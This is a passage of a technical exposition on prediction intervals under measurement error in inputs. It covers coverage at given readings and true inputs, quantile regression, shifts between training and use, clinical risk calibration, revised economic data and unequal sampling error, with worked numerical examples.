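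Carroll and Ruppert show that the mean squared residual of a direct fit approaches σ² + (1 − λ)β²σ_X², which is the full variance of the outcome at a given reading in the linear normal case. The analyst can estimate this variance without knowing the error variance, or even that the sensor is noisy.

Kukush and Senko prove that if every variable in their linear model is normal, the coverage of the resulting standard interval converges to the stated probability as the sample grows. If the scatter or the exact inputs have some other distribution, they offer a wider interval based on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random variable can fall far from its mean. For 95% coverage, this interval extends 4.47 residual standard deviations to each side instead of 1.96, or 9.2 instead of 4.0 in the running example. In large samples its coverage is at least 95% and usually much higher,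 so it is usually wider than necessary.

Jiang and Ma reach a similar conclusion for curved relations. They show that two methods give valid intervals despite ignoring the measurement error. The first is a flexible regression of the outcome on the reading. The second fits the true relation's formula with the reading in place of the true input. This second method gives inconsistent estimates of the formula's coefficients, but its intervals are still valid because the analyst sets their width from the errors the fitted formula makes. With a very flexible model, these errors should come from cases not used in the fitting, since such a model can follow its training data too closely and leave residuals that are too small.

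The same reasoning lets an analyst check any prediction interval by counting how many new outcomes fall inside it. The check needs enough new pairs of readings and outcomes from the sensor that will be in use. In the running example, an interval that accounts only for scatter would miss about a third of the outcomes, which would be obvious after a hundred cases.

Prediction intervals become too narrow when their width leaves out noise that is present in the new readings. Ignoring input error does not always cause this. An analyst who fits a model to noisy readings and takes the width from the residuals gets the right marginal coverage for new cases from the same population with equally noisy readings. According to Kukush and Senko, however, the input errors usually differ between the experimental data used to fit a model and the real-world case it is used to predict.

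## Overall coverage and coverage at particular input values

In the running example, the direct fit with a width taken from its own residuals gives the interval 1.6W ± 4.02. It covers 95% of outcomes both overall and at each reading, because the outcomes at every reading are normal with the same variance of 4.2. Its coverage still varies with the true input. When the relation is curved, an interval of constant width does not cover 95% of outcomes at every reading.

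### Coverage at a given true input

Among cases with a true input of x, the outcome misses the centre of the interval by

Y − 1.6W = 0.4x + scatter − 1.6U,

which has mean 0.4x and variance 1 + 2.56 = 3.56. The mean is not zero because the direct fit shrinks readings towards the population average. At a true input of 6, the interval is 2.4 too low on average, and it covers only 80% of outcomes. At a true input of 4, coverage is 90%, and almost all the misses are outcomes above the interval. Coverage near the mean is about 97%, which makes up for the shortfall, since fewer than 5% of true inputs are more than 4 from the mean.

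By contrast, the interval 2W ± 4.38 covers 95% of outcomes at every true input, because the error of its centre, Y − 2W, is the scatter minus 2U, which does not depend on x. Its coverage does, however, vary with the reading.

| Value of the true input or reading | 1.6W ± 4.02, at that true input | 1.6W ± 4.02, at that reading | 2W ± 4.38, at that true input | 2W ± 4.38, at that reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
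| 0 | 97% | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 90% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| 6 | 80% | 95% | 95% | 83% |

Which kind of coverage is appropriate depends on how the interval will be used. Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, contrasts an insurer with a tester. The insurer charges the same premium to everyone who made the same number of claims this year, so the right standard is coverage given the reading (here, the number of claims), which averages over all those people. For the tester, students with the same score on a 20-question test can differ in ability, so an interval that works on average over those students may fail for a particular one.

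Hoff studies intervals for the true value itself, with no scatter around it. When the true values and the errors have equal variance, a standard 95% interval based on shrinkage contains the true value more than 95% of the time near the mean, but only about 41% of the time, by Hoff's formula, when the true value is three standard deviations from the mean. Hoff points out that the outlying cases are often the ones of most concern, such as students with low ability or counties with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses.

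These failures are worse for the people affected when they repeat. If a town's true input stays at 6, the interval computed from each day's new reading misses the outcome about one day in five, nearly always in the same direction. An analyst can't identify such towns from a single reading, because most readings of 6 come from lower true inputs. If earlier readings or a county's geology help identify them, the analyst can add that information to the regression.

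A method can borrow information from other cases without losing coverage for the unusual ones. Hoff describes one, based on work by Pratt in 1963, that keeps 95% coverage whatever a group's true value and uses data from the other groups only to make the intervals shorter on average. In data from 916 households in 82 Minnesota counties, its intervals were narrower than those from the usual county-by-county method in 77 counties, and the usual intervals were 30% wider on average. The method assumes that measurements within each county are normally distributed, but its coverage does not depend on a correct model of how the counties differ.

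### Selecting cases by what happened

The air sensor studies illustrate how prediction intervals can have good overall coverage but miss a pollution peak. In simulations by Heffernan and colleagues with one reference site and 50 other sensors, the intervals from an ordinary regression covered close to 95% of true concentrations. In Baltimore, however, the regression's interval missed the true value on 23 December 2019, when pollution reached unhealthy levels. The test site had only five measurements that month, which is too few to estimate coverage.

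Heffernan and colleagues propose regressing the sensor reading on the true concentration and then inverting the line, which corresponds to using 2W in the running example. By itself, this gave slightly larger errors than ordinary regression overall but smaller ones at high concentrations. Their full method also uses current reference measurements and the similarity between nearby sites. In the main simulations, it reduced the typical error by at least 20% and gave narrower intervals, with coverage still close to 95%. In Baltimore, its intervals contained the true value on all five days. The full method works better than a steeper line alone because the additional information reduces the uncertainty about the true concentration.

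The true concentration is the quantity to predict in this study, so picking out days when it was high selects cases by their outcome, which is a harsh test even for a perfect forecaster. In the running example, the interval 2X ± 1.96, computed from the exact input, has 95% coverage at every input but only 90% among cases where the outcome was 12. The direct fit's interval covers 72% of those cases. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) argues that evaluations can group cases by forecast but that grouping them by outcome is problematic. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters judged only when disasters occur have an incentive to exaggerate the danger, because nobody counts their false alarms. A city that worries about missed pollution peaks has good reason to lower its warning threshold, but the missed peaks alone do not show that the intervals were miscalibrated.

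### Curved relations

When the relation is curved, coverage can also fail at particular readings, where the analyst can see which cases are at risk. Suppose that Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂X² + scatter, with normal inputs and errors, and let m be the average true input behind a reading. Kukush and Senko show that the variance of the outcome at that reading is

σ² + (β₁ + 2β₂m)² λσ_U² + 2β₂²(λσ_U²)².

The first term is the scatter. The second is the remaining variance of the true input, λσ_U², multiplied by the square of the curve's slope at m. The third accounts for the curve's bend over the range of plausible true inputs, so it remains even at the bottom of the curve, where the slope is zero.

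In an example with a smaller error, let X be standard normal, let the error and the scatter each have variance 0.25, and let Y = X² + scatter. The reliability ratio is again 0.8, and the variance of Y at a given reading is 0.33 + 0.8m², where m is the expected value of X at that reading. This variance averages 0.97 over all readings, so an analyst who computes one width from all the residuals gets an interval that extends 1.93 to each side of the prediction. The table treats the outcomes at each reading as normal.

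| Reading | Average true input (m) | Average outcome | Variance of outcome | Coverage of the ± 1.93 interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | above 99% |
| 1.25 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.13 | 93% |
| 2.5 | 2 | 4.2 | 3.53 | 70% |

Overall coverage is about 94%, because only 2.5% of readings are 2.5 or more from zero. More data would not help while the interval width stays constant. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) shows that coverage at particular inputs can stay far from the stated level even with unlimited data, when the spread varies or the analyst has fitted a straight line to a curve. Giertych and colleagues ran simulations with noisy inputs and found that coverage was correct over all regions together, but in one region it was correct only after they adjusted the method.

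### A cautious interval for the quadratic

Kukush and Senko also construct an interval meant to have at least the stated coverage at every reading in large samples. The direct fit supplies the curve, 0.2 + 0.64W², and the average residual variance of 0.97. The variance at a particular reading depends on the reliability ratio as well. When the mean input is zero and the curve has no linear term, it differs from the average by

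4b²σ_W²(1/λ − 1)(w² − σ_W²),

where b is the fitted coefficient of 0.64 and σ_W² is the variance of the readings, 1.25. The same fitted curve could come from accurate readings of a gently curved relation or from poor readings of a sharply curved one. The second possibility implies much more variance at extreme readings. Because 1/λ grows without limit as λ approaches zero, the variance has no upper bound unless the analyst can rule out very unreliable readings. Kukush and Senko therefore assume a known lower bound on λ, no greater than 0.5, and use it in place of λ. They then apply Chebyshev's inequality, since the outcomes at a given reading are not normal.

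With a lower bound of 0.5 on the reliability ratio, the interval at a reading of 2.5 extends about 15 to each side, although 3.7 would be enough for roughly 95% coverage. In this example, the data support a higher bound. The variance of the scatter cannot be negative, so under this model an average residual variance of 0.97 rules out reliability ratios below about 0.75. Raising the bound to 0.75 narrows the interval to about 9 on each side.

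The published formula also needs a correction near the mean, where the difference from the average variance is negative and using the lower bound makes it too negative. At a reading of 0, with a lower bound of 0.5, the interval shrinks to a single point. Setting negative differences to zero fixes this. The derivation also contains an algebraic error when the mean input is not zero, which analysts can avoid by subtracting the mean from the readings first.

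### Skewed outcomes

A prediction interval depends on the shape of the outcome distribution at each reading, as well as its variance. At a reading of 2.5, about 95% of true inputs lie between 1.12 and 2.88, symmetrically around 2. Their squares lie between 1.3 and 8.3, so the lower end is 2.9 below the average outcome of 4.2 and the upper end is 4.1 above it.

A symmetric interval with the correct variance, 4.2 ± 3.7, covers slightly more than 95% of outcomes at that reading, but about 3.9% lie above it and only 0.7% below. The upper limit therefore fails more than five times as often as the lower one, which matters to someone who needs to know how high the outcome might go. An interval that leaves 2.5% on each side runs from about 1.1 to 8.4. At a reading of 0, the corresponding interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.4, less than a third as wide.

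### Quantile regression on the recorded input

Quantile regression can estimate these limits directly. Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome at each reading, whereas quantile regression estimates the value that a chosen share of outcomes fall below. To estimate the 97.5% quantile, it penalises each unit of distance above the curve 39 times as heavily as each unit below it. The total penalty is lowest when 2.5% of outcomes lie above the curve. A second curve, fitted to the 2.5% quantile, gives the lower limit of the interval.

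Like the direct fit, this method needs only pairs of readings and outcomes. The gap between the two curves can widen where the outcomes are more variable, and the curves need not be equally far from the average, so the method handles both changing variance and skewness. The curves must be flexible, because straight lines would not fit the quadratic example.

The curves describe outcomes at a given reading, and they can differ a good deal from the quantiles at a given true input. Chesher (2017), in *Understanding the Effect of Measurement Error on Quantile Regressions*, derives an approximation for small errors. Suppose that a quantile at true input x is b(x) + a, where a is the same quantile of the scatter. Replacing the true input with a reading w adds approximately three terms:

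- σ_U² b′(w) g′(w), where g is the logarithm of the density of the true inputs. This flattens the curve around a peak in that density and steepens it around a trough;
- ½σ_U² b″(w), which reduces the curvature;
- ½σ_U² b′(w)² s, where s is positive for high quantiles and negative for low ones if the scatter has a single peak. This moves the quantiles apart, most of all where the curve is steep.

For normal scatter, s is a/σ². Chesher suggests using the density of the readings in the first term, since the analyst can estimate it. In the running example, this gives exactly the right slope of 1.6. The third term is much less accurate there because the error is not small compared with the scatter. It puts the quantiles 3 times as far from the median as the scatter alone would, while the correct factor is 2.05.

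Chesher's simulations used 400 pairs, a true slope of 1 and a reliability ratio of 0.75. Quantile regression on the readings gave slopes averaging about 0.75. A correction that used the known error variance brought the averages within 3.6% of the true slope. Estimating the error variance from the same data instead made the slopes roughly four times as variable. *Endogenous Quantile Regression with Measurement Error in Dependent Variable* (2026) cites methods that recover the quantiles at a given true input from repeated readings or from instruments (variables related to the true input but not to the error). Someone predicting outcomes from new readings does not need to correct for the error in this way.

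Estimation error is a bigger obstacle for prediction. Out of 1,000 pairs in the quadratic example, only about 13 would have readings of 2.5 or more. That is too few to locate the value that 2.5% of their outcomes exceed, so the fitted curve at those readings depends mostly on the shape the analyst assumes. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proves that quantile regression tends to undercover even when the true quantiles are linear and the analyst fits a linear model. When there are many inputs, it traces most of the shortfall to error in the estimated coefficients.

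*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) corrects overall coverage by adjusting the two curves on held-out cases, but this does not guarantee coverage at each reading. Barber, Candès and colleagues explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that when readings are continuous, a method that guaranteed it without such assumptions would have to give intervals too wide to be informative. The data contain hardly any cases with exactly the same reading, so an analyst has to assume that outcomes at nearby readings are similar.

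Analysts can still look for failures by training a classifier to predict from the inputs whether each interval will contain its outcome, as Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) do in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*. If the classifier predicts better on new cases than a constant 95% probability does, coverage must vary with the inputs or be constant at some other level. Given only readings, this check could detect the problem in the quadratic example, but it would find nothing wrong with 1.6W ± 4.02 in the linear one. To detect the 80% coverage at a true input of 6, analysts would need the true inputs for a subsample.

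## When the noise or the population changes between training and use

The direct fit and its interval suit new cases only if the true inputs and the errors have the same distributions as in the training data, which was Lindley's condition. Either distribution can change. A study may average four blood pressure readings per patient while a clinic takes only one, and a city may fit a model to data from its clean suburbs and use it beside a motorway. An analyst who knows what has changed can calculate the effect on coverage and often correct for it.

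### A fixed line under new conditions

Suppose an analyst predicts a + bW and keeps using this line where the true inputs have mean μ′ and variance v′ and the sensor's error has variance u′. The outcome depends on the true input as before. The prediction misses the outcome by

Y − a − bW = (β₀ − a) + (β − b)X + scatter − bU,

and this miss has

- mean (β₀ − a) + (β − b)μ′;
- variance σ² + (β − b)²v′ + b²u′.

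The population affects the miss only through β − b, the gap between the true slope and the fitted one, and the noise affects it only through b. If the miss is normal with mean B and standard deviation S, an interval that extends h to each side of the prediction covers the outcome with probability Φ((h − B)/S) − Φ((−h − B)/S).

In the running example, the direct fit is 1.6W ± 4.02. Its mean error is 0.4μ′ and its error variance is 1 + 0.16v′ + 2.56u′. The table changes one condition at a time, and its last column gives the interval that a new direct fit would approach under those conditions.

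| Conditions at use | Mean error | Error variance | Coverage of 1.6W ± 4.02 | Interval after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 0 | 0 | 1.64 | 99.8% | 2W ± 1.96 |
| Noise variance 1 (unchanged) | 0 | 4.2 | 95% | 1.6W ± 4.02 |
| Noise variance 2 | 0 | 6.76 | 88% | 1.33W ± 4.93 |
| Noise variance 4 | 0 | 11.88 | 76% | W ± 5.88 |
| Mean true input 4 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 88% | 1.6 + 1.6W ± 4.02 |
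| Variance of true inputs 16 | 0 | 6.12 | 90% | 1.88W ± 4.28 |

Coverage falls most when the model was trained on exact inputs. Its interval, 2W ± 1.96, covers only 62% of outcomes once the noise variance reaches 1, as in the laboratory example earlier. When the variance rises from 1 to 2, the direct fit's coverage falls by only seven percentage points, because its interval already allows for some noise and its flatter slope passes less of the sensor's error into the prediction.

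If readings are more accurate at use than in training, coverage rises above 95%, but the analyst benefits little because the old interval is now wider than necessary. With exact inputs, it is twice as wide as it needs to be. If readings are noisier at use, predictions from the sensor can be worse than predictions that ignore it. Always predicting the population mean gives an error variance of 17, and the direct fit's error variance is higher than that once the noise variance exceeds 6.

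Coverage also varies with the reading, which the overall figures don't show. At a noise variance of 4, the average outcome at a reading of w is w, but the old line still predicts 1.6w, so its predictions are too extreme. Coverage is 82% at a reading of 0, 74% at 3 and 55% at 6. Widening the interval to ± 6.76 would bring overall coverage back to 95%, but coverage at a reading of 6 would still be only about 85%, and the interval would be wider than the refitted one.

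### When the true inputs shift

In the fifth row of the table, the sensor and the effect of the true input on the outcome are unchanged, but coverage drops to 88%. Nearly all the misses are outcomes above the interval, because the same reading now corresponds to a higher true input on average. In the old population, cases with a reading of 3 had an average true input of 2.4. When the population mean is 4, that average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2, and the average outcome at that reading rises from 4.8 to 6.4. The line fitted to the old population is 1.6 too low at every reading.

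Machine-learning methods for changing populations often assume "covariate shift", meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome at a given input does not. Here that assumption holds for the true input but not for the recorded one. A common remedy is to give more weight to training cases whose inputs are typical of the new population. Weighting by readings would not help, because the training cases with a reading of 3 would still have outcomes that average 4.8. Weighting by true inputs would work, but the analyst does not observe them.

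The assumption does hold for recorded inputs if somebody selects the new cases by their readings. Suppose a clinic refers every patient whose reading exceeds 3. The referred patients have higher readings than the training population, but a referred patient with a reading of 4 is just like a training patient with a reading of 4, so the old interval still covers 95% of outcomes. An analyst therefore can't decide whether to change the model from a rise in the average reading alone. A constant offset in the sensor would also raise the readings, but the analyst would then need to lower the predictions rather than raise them.

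An analyst who expects the population to change but doesn't know how might prefer the interval 2W ± 4.38. It covers 95% of outcomes at every true input, and therefore in any population, as long as the noise variance stays at 1. It is about 9% wider than the direct fit's interval. It is also more sensitive to an increase in noise, because its error variance, 1 + 4u′, grows faster with u′ than the direct fit's.

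Switching to the true slope does not always make predictions more accurate, even for unusual cases. Jonsson (1994), in *Prediction with a linear regression model and errors in a regressor*, treated the true inputs as fixed values and found that ordinary least squares predicts with a smaller mean squared error than a consistent estimator over a wide range around the training mean. In the running example, that range extends 3 to either side of the mean, or 1.5 standard deviations. Jonsson found that least squares could also predict more accurately when the true input follows a trend and the analyst predicts only the next observation.

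### Repairing the interval without new outcomes

If the analyst can collect new pairs of readings and outcomes, the simplest fix is to refit the model to them. But outcomes often arrive years later, as with a ten-year disease risk. In that case, the error-corrected fit, which Kukush and Senko dismissed when conditions stay the same, becomes useful again.

Take the case where the noise variance rises to 4. The error-corrected fit to the training data has a slope of 2 and a scatter variance of 1. In the new conditions the readings have variance 8, and repeated readings show that noise accounts for 4 of it. The true inputs therefore still have variance 4, and the reliability ratio is now 0.5. Combining the two sets of figures gives

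- slope: 2 × 0.5 = 1;
- variance of the outcome at a given reading: 1 + 2² × 0.5 × 4 = 9.

The new interval, W ± 5.88, has 95% coverage at every reading, and the analyst needed no new outcomes to compute it. The analyst did need the repeated readings, because a reading variance of 8 could also come from an unchanged sensor and true inputs with variance 7. In that case the slope should be 1.75 and the outcome variance at a given reading 4.5.

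When only the noise changes, the analyst needs to know only the difference between the two noise variances. If extra noise adds 3 to the readings' variance of 5, their covariance with the outcome stays at 8, so the new slope is 8/(5 + 3) = 1. The outcomes still have variance 17, so the residual variance is 17 − 8²/8 = 9. Jonsson adjusted least squares for this difference and found that the result behaved like ordinary least squares under equal error variances. If the new sensor's errors are distributed like the old ones plus independent extra noise, the analyst can get the same effect by adding artificial noise to the training readings and refitting. This also works for curved relations and flexible models. It doesn't work when the new sensor is less noisy, because the analyst cannot subtract noise from individual readings.

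There is no such shortcut when the population changes. True slopes of 1.6, 2 and 2.125 fit the training data equally well but now lead to different predictions. If the mean true input rises by 4, the average outcome at every reading rises by 0, 1.6 or 2.1, respectively. To choose between the slopes, an analyst has to know how noisy the original sensor was.

Ganse, Amemiya and Fuller addressed this problem in 1983 in work applied to earthquake magnitudes. Seismologists estimate magnitudes with error, and the earthquakes they want predictions for may differ from those used to fit the relation. According to Giertych and colleagues, the method allows the new input to come from a different distribution than the training inputs, but requires the measurement errors to stay normal with the same constant variance. It therefore covers the fifth and sixth rows of the table but not the changes in noise.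 Giertych and colleagues consider such assumptions hard to justify in astronomy, where error variances differ from object to object and are known only within bounds.

### Clinical predictors measured differently

Medical researchers have studied this mismatch in models that predict a patient's risk of disease. A yes-or-no outcome has no informative prediction interval, so these studies check the calibration of predicted risks rather than interval coverage. Of the patients given a risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should develop the disease. The studies are still relevant to intervals because a change in the distribution of outcomes for a given reading makes both predicted risks and intervals inaccurate.

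*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives blood pressure as an example. Research studies often average several readings taken under standard conditions, and clinics often do not. If the model in the running example were trained on averages of four readings and used with single ones, its 95% interval would cover about 80% of outcomes.

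Their simulations fitted a logistic regression to 2,000 patients and tested it on another 2,000, repeating this 10,000 times in each of 432 scenarios. In the single-predictor scenarios the true input had variance 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 in each sample. They report three measures:

- the C-statistic, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing;
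- the Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, where lower is better;
- the calibration slope, from a regression of the outcomes on the model's predicted log odds. A slope of 1 is correct, and a slope below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme.

| Random noise in the test sample | C-statistic, training | C-statistic, test | Brier score, training | Brier score, test | Calibration slope |
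|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than in training | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Less than in training | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 3.11 |

About half the simulated patients had the outcome, so predicting a 50% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.25. When the test inputs were noisier than the training inputs, the model scored slightly worse than that. When they were cleaner, the model ranked patients better than it had in training, which raised its C-statistic, but its predicted risks were much too close to the average, an error the C-statistic does not measure.

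The linear model explains most of this. If the distribution of the true inputs stays the same, regressing outcomes on the old predictions gives a slope equal to the new reliability ratio divided by the old one. For the three pairings with a noisier test sample, this slope is 0.63, 0.40 and 0.25, in line with the reported 0.38.

When Luijken and colleagues also refitted the model to the noisier inputs in a simulation with a million patients, the calibration slope was exactly 1, although the C-statistic was lower. They conclude that the miscalibration is caused by differences in measurement between settings rather than by measurement error itself. They credit Khudyakov and colleagues with proving in 2015 that measurement error doesn't affect calibration in the training sample. The error still reduces accuracy. Rahman and Taskin (2026), in *Gaussian Process Prediction under Gaussian Input Error*,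 cite the same work for the finding that random error can raise the Brier score and worsen the ranking of patients in probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression.

Error can also become differential after a model goes into use, if doctors measure more carefully when they suspect the disease. The calibration slope was 1.29 when the test sample had more precise readings for patients with the outcome, and 0.55 when it had less precise readings for them.

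Rosella, Corey and colleagues (2012), in *The influence of measurement error on calibration, discrimination, and overall estimation*, had earlier simulated how measurement error affects a fixed equation that predicts ten-year diabetes risk from body mass index (BMI). They ran 500 simulations with 9,177 men and 10,618 women, based on a telephone survey of Ontario residents linked to a diabetes registry. When random error made up as much as half the variance of reported height and weight, the C-statistic fell from 0.69 to 0.55 for men and from 0.72 to 0.63 for women. Random error also raised the average predicted risk by up to one percentage point, which the researchers had not expected. This probably happened because risk rises more and more steeply with BMI in this range, so overstating someone's BMI adds more predicted risk than understating it by the same amount removes. When everyone understated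 their weight by 3 kg, the average predicted risk for men fell by 1.4 points, but the ranking of people by risk hardly changed.

To judge calibration, Rosella and colleagues compared predicted and observed cases in ten risk groups and counted how often a test statistic stayed below a cutoff. The statistic stayed below it in 97% of simulations without random error, and in at least 80% when the reliability ratios for height and weight were about 0.8 or higher. These pass rates depend on the sample size, so they don't measure how wrong the predicted risks were. The simulation also treats the equation as correct for exact BMI, but the equation's coefficients came from a survey that recorded self-reported height and weight. Random error should therefore do less harm than the simulation suggests when someone applies the real equation to equally noisy self-reports, because the coefficients already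 reflect that noise.

Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, simulated models that predict the time until an event, with a million cases per dataset. Changing how a predictor was measured between training and use moved the ratio of observed to predicted survival from 1.00 to values between 0.89 and 1.19. In some scenarios the model was less accurate than giving everyone the same prediction.

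They then examined a published model of six-year diabetes risk, using data on 15,464 people from a Japanese hospital's examination programme. The hospital had measured BMI, and they tested how the model would perform if clinics used self-reported BMI instead. They took plausible error sizes from earlier comparisons of measured and reported BMI, altered the hospital's values accordingly, and recalculated the model's performance. Ranking and overall accuracy barely changed. In extreme cases the predicted risks were about 1.5 times too high, but the average risk was only around 1%, so they thought it unlikely that any clinical decision would change. Prediction intervals could be tested the same way, by adding the expected noise to the test inputs and counting how many outcomes the intervals still contain.

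### Preliminary and revised economic data

Statistical agencies publish an early estimate of economic output or spending and then revise it, in the United States typically for up to three and a half years. A forecaster who downloads today's figures therefore fits the model mostly to revised data but forecasts from the newest figures, which the agency has barely revised. Cole (1969), in *Data Errors and Forecasting Accuracy*, extrapolated US gross national product for 1953 to 1963 by three simple rules and found typical forecast errors 12% to nearly 40% larger with preliminary data than with revised data.

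Clements (2017), in *Assessing macro uncertainty in real-time when data are subject to revision*, worked out how data revisions affect prediction intervals. The effect depends on why the agency revises. Under "noise", the early estimate is the final value plus an independent error, which is classical error. Under "news", the early estimate leaves out information that arrives later, so the final value is the early estimate plus an independent revision, which has the structure of Berkson error.

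Suppose the final value each quarter is α times the previous one plus a random shock, and the agency revises each figure once. Let s² be the variance of the part of the shock that does not come from revisions, and r² the variance of the revision. With a long history of revised data, the fitted slope approaches α in both cases. The variances are:

| Reason for revision | Variance the fitted model reports | Variance needed for the next early estimate | Variance needed for the next final value |
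|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | s² | s² + (1 + α²)r² | s² + α²r² |
| News | s² + r² | s² + α²r² | s² + (1 + α²)r² |

Under noise, the interval is too narrow for either target. The noisy input contributes the usual term α²r², and the early estimate of the outcome adds its own error. Under news, the interval is too wide for the next early estimate, because the model was trained on final values, which contain information the early estimate will lack. It is too narrow for the final value. The best slope is still α under news, but under noise it is α times the reliability ratio of the early estimates, as for any classical error.

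Revisions to US output look more like news than noise. *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression* (Nalewaik, 2008) shows that early estimates of output growth vary less than revised ones. If the early estimates were the final values plus independent noise, they would vary more.

Clements tested the predictions on 25 US economic series, forecasting one quarter ahead from 1996 to 2011. The remedy was to train on data as fresh as the data used for forecasting, pairing each early estimate with the figures available just before it. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger had proposed this in 2003 for point forecasts. Statistical tests put seven of the series in the noise group and nine in the news group, with the rest unclear. Averaged over each group, the 75% intervals contained the next early estimate this often:

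| Group | Trained on the latest revised data | Trained on equally early data |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (7 series) | 66% | 74% |
| News (9 series) | 84% | 78% |

Coverage in both groups moved towards 75%, from above in one and from below in the other. Each series supplied only 58 forecasts, so the coverage figure for a single series has a standard error of about six percentage points. But matched training data made coverage more accurate in 21 of the 25 series for the 75% intervals, and in 18 for the 90% intervals. For most series the point forecasts were about equally accurate either way, so the improvement came mainly from the width of the intervals.

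The problem grows with the size of the revisions relative to the ordinary shocks to the economy. In simulations based on an estimated model of US output growth, with noise revisions and 200 quarters of data, 90% intervals trained on revised data covered 89% of outcomes. When Clements cut the standard deviation of the underlying shocks to one-fourth of its original value, coverage fell to 82%, while intervals trained on matched data still covered 89%.

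Training on matched data requires an archive of what the agency had published at each past date, here going back to 1984. To forecast final values, the forecaster must also discard the most recent quarters, whose final values do not exist yet. The alternative is to model the revisions and forecast from estimates of the true values. This is the economic counterpart of combining an error-corrected fit with the new noise. In *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models under macroeconomic data uncertainty*, Clements and Galvão (2022) found that this approach generally improved forecasts of the whole range of outcomes over conventional practice, especially for the United States.

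## Sampling error and shared instrument calibration error

In the examples so far, the errors in different readings are independent and have the same variance. Many real inputs satisfy neither assumption. One county's survey average may come from 2,000 respondents and another's from 20, which makes the second much noisier. If one badly calibrated instrument supplies a thousand readings, they may all be wrong in the same direction.

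### Averages of different numbers of observations

Averaging n independent observations divides the error variance by n, so units with more observations have more reliable inputs. Suppose a single observation in the running example has error variance 4, and equal numbers of units have 1, 4 and 16 observations. Their error variances are then 4, 1 and 0.25, which average 1.75. A direct fit to all the units approaches a slope of 8/(4 + 1.75), or 1.39, and its residuals give the interval 1.39W ± 4.75.

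| Observations per unit | Error variance | Coverage of 1.39W ± 4.75 | Interval suited to these units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 86% | W ± 5.88 |
| 4 | 1 | 98% | 1.6W ± 4.02 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 99% | 1.88W ± 2.73 |

The common interval covers 94% of outcomes overall, but it is too wide for well-sampled units and too narrow for poorly sampled ones. The intervals in the last column each have 95% coverage and are on average 11% narrower than the common interval.

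The slope of the prediction line has to change along with the width of the interval. Among units with a single observation and a reading of 6, the average outcome is 6, but the common line predicts 8.35 and its interval covers only 78% of outcomes.

An analyst who knows each unit's error variance σ²ᵢ can calculate the unit's reliability ratio λᵢ, estimate its true input as λᵢWᵢ + (1 − λᵢ)μ, and regress the outcomes on these estimates. In the running example, the slope of that regression approaches 2. The variance of the outcome for unit i is then σ² + β²λᵢσ²ᵢ. The adjustment in *Prediction with a linear regression model and errors in a regressor* gives the same slopes, with a slope of 8/(5.75 + u − 1.75) for a unit with error variance u.

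These calculations assume that the number of observations is unrelated to the true input. If large counties have bigger samples and higher incomes, an analyst should shrink each county's reading towards the average for counties of similar size. A flexible regression on the reading and the number of observations can estimate this adjustment from the data, if there are enough units of each size.

Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they estimate averages for areas with few respondents. *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation* (2013) describes a model by Ybarra and Lohr in which each area's input comes from a separate survey and has its own mean squared error, Cᵢ. They treat the true inputs as fixed unknown numbers, so the model has no population distribution to shrink the inputs towards. A prediction from the raw input then has variance σ² + β²Cᵢ. In the running example,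 this variance is 17 for a unit with one observation and 2 for a unit with 16, whereas shrinkage gives 9 and 1.94. Avoiding assumptions about the population therefore increases the variance substantially only when inputs are inaccurate.

### Predicting defoliation from gypsy moth eggs

Gypsy moth caterpillars can strip a forest of its leaves, and the number of egg masses helps predict the damage. *Measurement Error Models for Gypsy Moth Studies* (Buonaccorsi, 2005) provides data on both for 18 stands of about 60 hectares in three forests. Researchers sampled 10, 15 or 20 subplots of 0.01 hectares in each stand, at most about a third of one percent of its area. The data give each stand's mean egg mass density and percentage defoliation, their standard errors, and the covariance between the two sampling errors.

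The standard errors for egg density range from 3.6 to 28.3, a sixtyfold difference in variance, although the number of subplots differs only by a factor of two. Most of the difference in variance arises because egg masses are much patchier in some stands than in others, so an analyst who knew only the number of subplots would misjudge how reliable the density estimates are for many stands.

A direct fit to the 18 stands has a slope of 0.61. Correcting for the average sampling errors raises the slope to 0.83. For a new stand from the same forests, sampled in the same way, the correction is useful only if the stand's standard error is known and differs from the average.

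The analyst estimates the prediction error starting from the variance of recorded defoliation around the corrected line, which is 740. Sampling error in the egg counts contributes 165 to this and sampling error in defoliation contributes 18, while the correlation between the two errors reduces the total by 10. Removing these contributions leaves a scatter variance of 567. The analyst then adds the variance due to the new stand's egg count. If the true densities are normal, the total variance for predicting true defoliation ranges from 576 in the best-measured stand to 815 in the worst. The corresponding 95% intervals are ±47 and ±56 percentage points, before any allowance for estimating the line from only 18 stands.

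These widths are similar. A single interval width for all stands, based on the direct fit's residual variance of 697, would extend 52 points to each side. If centred correctly, the interval would cover about 97% of outcomes for the best-measured stand and 93% for the worst. Sampling error matters less here than in the running example because defoliation varies so much among stands with the same egg density. Even an exact egg count would leave an interval of ± 47 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so counting more subplots would hardly narrow it.

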